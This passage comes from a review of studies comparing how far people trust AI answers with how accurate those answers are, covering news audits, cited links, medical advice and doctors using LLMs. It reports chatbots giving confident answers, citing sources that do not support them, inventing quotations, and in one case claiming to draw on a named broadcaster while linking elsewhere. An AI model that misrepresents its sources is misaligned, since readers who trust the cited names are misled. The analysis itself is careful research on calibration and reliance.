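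The researchers say references create trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the researchers changed only one link per answer and left any others intact. The text of the answer also stayed the same, so people were not necessarily wrong to keep the same opinion of it after finding a broken link.

The inflation question is better evidence of misplaced trust, although Li and Aral did not plan it. Google's answer included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links still significantly raised trust in this answer. The title should have made a careful reader suspicious, so it seems few participants read even the titles of the sources. But this is only one question, and links did not significantly change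 trust in Google's other wrong answer, which was about vaccines.

The highlighting marked statements with valid references in green and statements that conflicted with other evidence online in orange. It lowered people's trust compared with plain answers, even when both colours appeared, and trust was lowest when only orange appeared. As in the *PaperTrail* experiment, people trusted an answer more when they saw sources they could check than when they saw the results of checking.

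### Trust in the names behind the links

People who don't open a link can still see which publisher it leads to. In July 2026, the trade magazine *Press Gazette* covered a survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom that measured how publishers' names affect trust in AI answers. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that trust in the AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source. It was about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

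The polling company Ipsos carried out the survey for the AOP, an association of British online publishers. The AOP has an interest in showing that AI companies benefit from its members' names, and Reeves writes on the publishers' behalf, referring to "our intellectual property". That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the pattern fits the experiment with links, but the correlation he reports doesn't establish his conclusion that citing respected publishers raises trust in the answer. People who trust a newspaper may be more inclined to trust other things, including AI answers. The survey also didn't compare trust with accuracy, so it can't show whether 90% is too high.

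Readers can reasonably trust an answer because of the publisher it cites if the assistant reports the publisher faithfully. But Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility was largely independent of whether it supported the claim. Readers who see a respected newspaper cited under a summary have good reason to trust the newspaper's article, but not to think that the summary matches it.

### How often do people open the links?

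The best measurement of how often people click the links in AI summaries comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and on 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

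The 1% click rate is probably a little too low. Pew collected the summaries in April by running the same searches again and counted only the first three links in each, so it missed clicks on any others. The comparison with searches that had no summary is also imperfect, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, which may require opening fewer pages even without a summary. But people may also open a link to read more about the subject, not to check the answer.

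People say they would click much more often than Pew recorded. In the AOP survey reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), 34% said they would open at least one media link in a Google search with an AI summary, 37% in Google's AI Mode, which answers in conversation, and 26% in ChatGPT. These figures are more recent than Pew's, but they are intentions rather than recorded clicks, and they give the share of people who would open a link, while Pew's figure is the share of visits on which people did. Even so, the difference is so large that people probably overestimate how often they check.

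Participants in Li and Aral's experiment were a little more active. Those with links made about 0.33 more clicks per page than those without. If all the extra clicks were on links, they opened about one link for every three answers and spent about 18 extra seconds per link opened. Participants with links also spent longer on the first three answers, but this difference later faded. People in an experiment are more likely to explore the page than people doing a quick search, so these figures are compatible with Pew's.

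People can have good reasons for rarely opening links. A wrong answer about how long to boil an egg does little harm, and if nine answers in ten are right, checking every one takes a lot of effort to catch few errors. But because people rarely open links, the links seldom serve as evidence.

### What people can learn from a link they don't open

Most people, then, take a link as a sign of reliability without checking it. Unopened links could still help them judge answers if correct answers usually came with visibly better links than wrong ones, but Oumi's results give little reason to expect that. Google's summaries cited Facebook in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, so someone who rejected only the answers that cited Facebook would still accept about 93% of the wrong ones.

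A footnote in a scholarly article is somewhat reassuring even to readers who don't look it up, because a scholar who invents sources risks her reputation. A language model has no reputation to lose, and can cite an unsuitable page as easily as a suitable one. Bad citations can damage its developer's reputation, but only if people open the links and notice.

Opening the links is more useful, because the reader can see whether the page supports the claim. But in Oumi's February 2026 test, someone who accepted only answers that the linked pages fully supported would have rejected 56% of the correct ones. This would be severe underreliance, even if the rule also caught every wrong answer. When a page doesn't confirm an answer, the reader mainly learns that she needs to check other sources.

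## Does trust in AI answers about the news match what audits find?

Few readers can check a chatbot's account of last week's events against what they already know. Journalists can, so broadcasters have had them systematically audit large numbers of such answers. Polling companies, meanwhile, have asked the public whether it trusts AI for news. The audit and poll percentages measure different things, so comparing them directly doesn't show whether the trust is deserved.

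### How the broadcasters' audit worked

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest of these audits with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. ChatGPT used GPT-4o, and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

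The organisers chose 30 core questions from those audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked all four assistants these questions, and some broadcasters added questions about local or national news. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible."

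Journalists from the broadcasters then marked each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the wording of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the source given supports the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- whether it adds a point of view that the source doesn't contain
- whether it gives enough context for a non-expert

On each criterion, the journalist chose between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know".

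Of the 2,709 marked answers to the core questions in the EBU audit, 45% had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%), context (14%) and the confusion of opinion with fact (6%). If "some issues" also count, 81% of the answers had a problem. The EBU's total of more than 3,000 answers also includes answers to the broadcasters' own questions.

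### A "significant issue" is not the same as a wrong answer

An answer counts toward the 45% if it has a significant problem on any one criterion. Only 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem, so more than half of the 45% did not. Many of those may have been true but had a link that didn't support them, or no link.

The audit found a serious accuracy problem in one in five answers, but BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), a survey that the BBC published alongside the audit, reports that 45% of answers had "at least one significant error". Readers could easily conclude from this that AI assistants get almost half of news questions wrong.

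Answers with significant issues other than sourcing were not always wrong about what the person asked. Journalists found such issues in 18% of the answers to "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The problems with the Türkiye answers were more likely in the details around a correct "no" than in calling the country a member. For example, Perplexity's answer to the German broadcaster ZDF included an altered quotation from the European Parliament without attributing it.

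Other answers were wrong. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. The 20% therefore includes both wrong answers and right answers with serious mistakes. Some of the remaining 80% also contain errors, since a journalist could mark a small mistake as "some issues".

The instruction at the start of each question may have raised the sourcing figure. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 54% of its answers, Gemini claimed to draw on an organisation such as Radio France but linked to a different one, or to nothing. The EBU suggests that the instruction might have caused this, because Gemini said it was following the instruction without finding the broadcaster's articles. Ordinary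 users seldom type such an instruction. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with significant sourcing issues from 31% to about 18%. The accuracy figure hardly changes, because all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The journalists also work for organisations with a stake in the result. The EBU uses the audit to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' work, and for regulators to look at how easily people can find that work in AI answers. This stake matters more when journalists judge whether to rate a problem as "some" or "significant", or complain about how an assistant treated their own employer, but it is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT got the pope wrong.

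### Some news questions are much riskier than others

Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of those about the death toll in Myanmar, but in only 14% of those about Elon Musk's birthplace. The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly, involved many figures or required them to tell opinion from fact. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that the assistants often combine articles from different dates into one account.

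A person who knew this could trust an assistant with settled facts and check the rest. The answers give little help in deciding what to check, because the assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC audit. The broadcasters also complained that the answers sound confident even when the facts are unclear, which fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that a model's explanations don't reveal its confidence.

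### Have the answers improved?

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Those results are roughly comparable with the BBC's part of the new audit, but not with the EBU's multilingual results.

| BBC answers with significant issues | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
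| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall from 51% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples are small enough that the fall in accuracy problems could be. Accuracy problems fell only for Gemini (from 46% to 25%) and Copilot, not for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The answers seem to have become better presented and sourced, but there is less evidence that they became more accurate.

The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first test to free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the assistants improved by more than the table shows. The EBU also notes small differences in method between the tests.

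Other audits give different impressions because they count different things. The EBU cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which reported in 2025 that the rate of false information in chatbots' answers on news topics had nearly doubled in a year. Over the same period, the share of questions they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero. An assistant that starts answering every question can give more correct answers as well as more false ones.

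Xu and colleagues found that 11% of individual claims in Google's summaries were unsupported, while the EBU found sourcing problems in 31% of whole answers, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show that Google's summaries are better sourced.

### How many people trust AI for news?

The BBC and Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 in the United Kingdom in May 2025, as the audit was starting. Just over a third said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information, and about half of those under 35 did. The audit's foreword describes this group as a third of adults who "completely trust" AI to do so. That wording implies that they expect no mistakes, when they may allow for a few.

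People also seem more cautious in principle than in practice. In the same survey, 64% agreed that watching out for errors in AI content is important, but only 38% agreed that they would question an AI summary. Both figures count what Ipsos calls instinctive agreement, which it measures by how quickly people respond to a statement.

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, asks about chatbots in many more countries. Its Digital News Report 2026 surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets in January and February, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026). The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

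The 20% is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't get news this way. About a tenth of respondents get news from chatbots each week, and if 44% of them and 17% of everyone else trust it, the average is 20%. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts the share who do in the United Kingdom at 4%, the lowest of any market. Most people in the BBC's survey were probably judging AI news summaries by their reputation, or by those they had seen in search results.

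Countries with more trust in chatbots also have more people who use them for news. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to try them, or trust may grow with use. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

Trust is much higher in the institute's latest survey. The polling company YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Eight percent had used AI for news in the past week, and 72% of those users trusted the answers they got, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* by Simon (2026), one of the report's three authors. Trust was about the same among people who used AI for factual questions (75%) or for advice (76%).

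Two surveys by the same institute in the same year therefore put trust among chatbot users at 44% and 72%. The surveys covered different countries, but the wording of the question probably matters too. Someone could reasonably trust "the answers you get", which are replies to their own questions, more than "news from AI chatbots", which covers everything chatbots produce for everyone. People also distinguish between AI that answers their questions and AI that replaces journalists. Only 12% feel comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and Santamato (2026) reports in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* that in six of the countries, people who expect AI to make news less trustworthy outnumber those who expect the opposite by 17 percentage points.

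People can also trust an AI answer without thinking it is the best one available. Simon reports that 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

### Do people who use chatbots for news check the answers?

Trusting an answer is less risky for people who read the article behind it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of users trust chatbot news and that 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, including people who never use chatbots for news, so the two figures don't show that hardly any users check.

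In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through. If the 4% are all among the 9%, a little under half of users say they click through that often. The true share may well be lower, since the clicks Pew Research Center recorded in Google fell short of the intentions people reported to Ipsos. About half of those who click do so because they want more detail. Compared with people who click from search engines or social media, chatbot users more often click to check the news or learn about its source.

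### Whom do people blame for errors?

In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 84% of people said that finding a factual error in an AI summary would greatly affect how much they trusted it, and 76% said the same of a sourcing error. These answers are predictions about errors that people know about. In Li and Aral's experiment, a bad link hardly lowered trust when nobody pointed it out. Ipsos showed everyone a real AI summary containing an error, and told half of them that journalists had checked it and found one. After people learned that summaries may contain mistakes, the share who instinctively rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was 11 percentage points higher. Since every summary was faulty, the experiment can't show whether people trust sound summaries more than faulty ones.

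How much people blamed the news outlet that an assistant named depended on how researchers asked. When people assigned fault for an error, 20% assigned a high degree to the AI technology, 18% to the company that provides it and 13% to the news provider. When shown a statement that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, 35% instinctively agreed. According to the foreword to the EBU audit, 42% of adults would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

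If readers blame the cited news outlet for an assistant's mistakes, they could trust accurate journalism too little as well as trusting AI too much. In one answer to the BBC, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and gave two quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere, citing BBC articles for all three. A reader who learned that the quotations were wrong but didn't open the articles might well think less of the BBC. In six workshops with 36 people, Ipsos found that participants tended to blame the AI for a wrong date, but leaned towards blaming the named source when a mistake changed the meaning of a story.

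### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

The foreword to the EBU audit compares the survey with the audit and refers to "misplaced confidence". That may be right, but subtracting one percentage from the other can't establish it. The audit gives at least three figures for the share of sound answers, and the Reuters Institute gives three for the share of people who trust them. Each entry below is the share of people who trust the answers minus the share of answers that are sound, in percentage points.

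| | Public, 20% trust | Users, 44% trust | People who used AI for news, 72% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no issue at all, 19% | +1 | +25 | +53 |
| Answers with no significant issue, 55% | −35 | −11 | +17 |
| Answers with no significant accuracy issue, 80% | −60 | −36 | −8 |

Depending on the pair, the result is severe overtrust, severe undertrust or an almost perfect match. None of these results shows whether trust matches accuracy, because the share of people who trust AI answers is not an estimate of how many answers are right. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who also co-wrote the institute's AI reports, writes in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use* (2025) that its surveys show whether people trust these systems, not whether they should.

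Suppose person $i$ expects a share $c_i$ of answers to be sound, and will tell a pollster that she trusts AI if that share is at least $t_i$. Among $n$ people, a survey then measures

$$\text{share who trust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,c_i \ge t_i\,]$$

Audit results should be compared with the average of $c_i$, which the survey doesn't measure. Suppose 80% of answers are sound and all 100 people in a survey expect exactly that, so nobody overtrusts or undertrusts. The survey would show 0% trust if they all say "I trust it" only when they expect at least 90% of answers to be sound, and 100% trust if that threshold is 75%. Non-users may have stricter standards than users, in which case we could infer little from the difference between 17% and 44% about how accurate each group thinks chatbots are.

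The audited answers also differ from the ones people get. The EBU gave its 30 questions equal weight, but people don't ask them equally often. ECO reports that 46% of those who use AI for news use it to get the latest news, a kind of question the assistants answered badly, and that 49% use it for follow-up questions, which can be about anything. In 2025, someone who asked only questions like the one about the trade war would have gotten answers with significant issues nearly half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for someone who asked only questions like the one about the World Cup. The same level of trust could be far too high for the first person and about right for the second. The 2026 surveys also took place at least seven months after the broadcasters collected their answers, and developers have changed their models since then.

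Without this information, only extreme beliefs can be checked against the audit. One man in the Ipsos workshops said that with AI "you'd expect it to give out the right answer no matter what", which is overtrust on any reading of the results. But the surveys don't show how many people share his view.

### What a survey would have to ask

To compare trust with accuracy directly, researchers would need people to estimate how often an assistant makes mistakes. They could ask, "Out of 100 answers that ChatGPT gives to questions about the news, how many contain a serious factual error?" They would have to explain what counts as serious, with examples from the audit, and ask about the same assistant and period that the audit covered. They could then compare the average estimate with the error rate of about 20% that journalists found. Dreyfuss and Raux collected estimates of this kind for school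 mathematics.

Average trust could match average accuracy even if trust in individual answers did not, as in their experiment, where overtrust on easy problems offset undertrust on hard ones. To detect this, researchers would have to show people individual answers that journalists had already marked, with sound and faulty answers in their natural proportions, and ask how likely each is to be free of serious error. The EBU's 2,709 marked answers would be suitable. Researchers could then calculate calibration error and AUC for news, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia, and see whether readers doubt answers about the trade war more than answers about the World Cup.

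Neither design covers the questions people ask on their own. To study those, volunteers would have to share their conversations about the news and rate each answer when they read it. Journalists would then mark the same answers, with two of them marking some answers independently. If the two often disagreed about which problems are significant, some of the apparent gap between trust and accuracy would come from the marking, because no reader's confidence could match both verdicts.

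## How well do people judge medical advice from a chatbot?

Researchers have shown people individual medical answers that experts had already graded for accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer people's medical questions. They had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too, and asked four doctors whether each of its answers was accurate. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

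### Rating written answers

Each doctor answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers labelled an answer "high accuracy" if no doctor said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and "low accuracy" if most said "maybe" or "no". By this rule, 56% of GPT-3's answers were high accuracy and 44% were low. They then chose 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 that doctors had written on HealthTap.

In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training each rated ten of these answers. They didn't know who had written the answers, and were told to imagine they had asked their own doctor each question.

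| Answers | Called valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.66 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.42 |

People called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only eight points less than for the high-accuracy ones. Treating "yes" and "no" as two levels of confidence gives an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.59 for trivia, but their participants gave probabilities, which hold more information than a yes or no, so medical answers aren't necessarily harder to judge.

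Shekar and colleagues write that people showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice. The average of 3.85 out of 5 leans towards following it, but people's willingness to follow the advice or seek medical attention didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. The doctors also rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and strength, not for harm. One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A patient who believed GPT-3 would be wrong about the treatment, but a surgeon would have to agree to operate before the patient came to any harm.

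A bigger problem with the label "low accuracy" is that the four doctors knew they were marking AI answers, and a follow-up test suggests that this affected their marks. Three of them also marked the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other doctors marked both kinds without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been about as good as a doctor's, in which case people were right to call them valid.

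The HealthTap answers are also a weak standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually post on such forums voluntarily and may aim to be useful rather than thorough. Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers), which could explain some of the preference for AI. The study is good evidence that lay readers barely notice the faults doctors see in AI answers, but weaker evidence that they trust AI too much compared with doctors.

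Another group of 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Another 100 people saw answers randomly labeled as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but had no detectable effect on the low-accuracy ones.

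### Describing symptoms and choosing among suggestions

These readers judged finished answers to other people's questions, but someone who is ill has to describe the problem first and then decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to act on. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose how urgently to seek help, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or whatever source they would normally use at home.

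When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of urgency 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right urgency less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right urgency no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times theirs.

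In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, 20 to 30 percentage points less often than when they worked from the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information. Users then left correct suggestions out of their final answers, which lowered the share that named a relevant condition by another 30 points or more.

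That second loss is a failure of judgement. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were correct. People gave about 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and about 39% of these were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so people chose only slightly better than chance, much like Shekar and colleagues' readers. People might have done better if the models had ranked their suggestions clearly or included ways to tell the conditions apart.

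The models also contributed to the problem. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Neither user could have known from their own conversation that a small change in wording would reverse the advice.

Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict how real people would fare. Simulations can still show how much a model's accuracy depends on what the patient says. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 cases from a medical exam. Talking with an ordinary simulated patient, instead of receiving the whole case at once, changed each model's accuracy by no more than six points. When a cognitive bias distorted the patient's account, every model's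 accuracy fell markedly. Conversation itself therefore does little to reduce accuracy, at least when the patient is another program that reports its symptoms accurately.

### Doctors who score lower than the model they consult

Doctors know what information matters and can recognise a bad suggestion, so they ought to judge a chatbot's advice better than the public does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in November and December 2023. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they couldn't have been in GPT-4's training text. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4.

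Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on the cases, and doctors without it had a median of 74%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

A doctor who copied GPT-4's answers to the researchers' prompts would have outscored most of the doctors who used it in their own way. The trial didn't record which of GPT-4's suggestions doctors saw and rejected, so it can't show whether they underrelied on it. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written worse prompts than the researchers, who had refined theirs over several rounds. If so, many doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,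 notes that this explanation is untested, as is the possibility that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

The score also measures more than whether the diagnosis was right. Doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for findings that supported or opposed it, and for sensible next steps, while the final diagnosis was worth at most two points. A model can list every relevant finding in seconds, but a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out the obvious ones. The model's result comes from only six cases, each answered three times, and the confidence interval for its advantage runs from 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 probably did better than the doctors on these cases, but the margin is very uncertain.

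The same model did help doctors with a different kind of task, answering questions about how to manage a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors that ended in April 2024, those who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who didn't.

### When doctors take advice and when they resist it

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded how advice changed each doctor's answers, which Goh and colleagues' trial couldn't show. The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from Llama 4 Scout, an open model connected to a library of guidelines, textbooks and case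 reports so that it could cite its sources. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the wrong advice was the model's own.

Doctors got 70.8% of the questions right alone and 82.6% after seeing the advice. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Chanda and colleagues used the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed: how often doctors who were wrong at first switched to correct advice (110 of 171 cases, 64.3%), and how often doctors who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice (31 of 48 cases, 64.6%).

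The two rates are almost equal, but because the model was usually right, doctors held on to a wrong answer despite correct advice more often (61 times) than they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (17 times). The model was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions for which the researchers report its accuracy in detail, so these doctors, like those in Goh and colleagues' trial, probably scored lower with the model than the model did alone. A doctor who always followed the model would have scored higher on average, but would also have accepted all its errors.

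Doctors also judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and their reliance differed greatly depending on what they decided.

| | No source judged to support the answer | At least one source judged to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Right at first, resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Checking the sources was generally useful. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But doctors who had the correct answer usually gave it up when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one.

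Chanda and colleagues describe the apparent support as a signal that can lead doctors to defer to wrong advice. The table alone can't establish that, because the doctors judged the sources themselves, and a doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The researchers told participants to rate the answer and its support separately, and repeated this above every rating, but participants may not have managed to do so. The wrong-advice figures also come from only 48 decisions.

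### Deliberately wrong recommendations

Other researchers have deliberately put errors into the advice, as Shaw and Nave did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

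Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18 points. The second group's averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, roughly 28 points in the score and 37 in the accuracy of the top diagnosis.

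The study compared good advice with faulty advice and had no group that worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from faulty advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis on her own is no less accurate when the AI misses it too. Another experiment, which did have a baseline, suggests that faulty advice can do harm. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic task became significantly less accurate than their baseline when AI recommendations were wrong, though the review doesn't present this as a finding about language models in particular.

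In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the verdicts of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

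So despite their training, doctors who saw only the recommendations made less use of them than they could have. We can't tell from the total score whether the ratings helped them reject the errors or accept the sound advice with less hesitation. Nor can we separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the ratings for individual cases.

### How accurate do users think chatbots are?

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% who use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat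 helpful and 5% not very or not at all helpful.

Helpful information can contain errors, though. A chatbot that explains one value in a lab result wrongly may still help someone ask their doctor better questions. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier Pew survey, conducted in October 2025, that asked 5,111 adults about accuracy. Among people who got health information from chatbots, 18% called it extremely or very accurate, 23% called it not very or not at all accurate, and most chose "somewhat accurate". Among those who got information from health care providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites.

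Users therefore seem to rate chatbots as more helpful than accurate, although the two surveys took place eight months apart and defined users differently. These users were cautious about chatbots in general, whereas the readers in Shekar and colleagues' study judged specific answers and called nearly nine in ten of the doubtful ones valid. Those readers didn't know which answers came from an AI, which may explain some of the difference.

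Pew Research Center reports that 45% of people who often get health information from chatbots call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. The survey can't show whether using chatbots raises trust or trust leads people to use them. Half of Americans say it is at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate, so many people would find it hard to tell whether this trust is deserved.

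A poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* (2026). Skipping the follow-up is often the right decision for a mild cold, so the figure alone isn't evidence of overreliance.

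### How accurate are the models of 2026?

Whether users' trust is deserved depends on what they ask. Asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor is among the riskiest uses, because a wrong answer can delay urgent care. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and undertriage means advising less urgent care than a patient needs.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The tool recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to get an evaluation within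 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends in the case played down the symptoms, the odds that its advice changed in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) audited 150 responses from each of three general chatbots to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems, and found far fewer errors of this kind.

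| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency exactly right | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Urgency right or acceptable | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| High-risk cases undertriaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| High-risk cases with every warning sign recognised | 88% | 78% | 68% |

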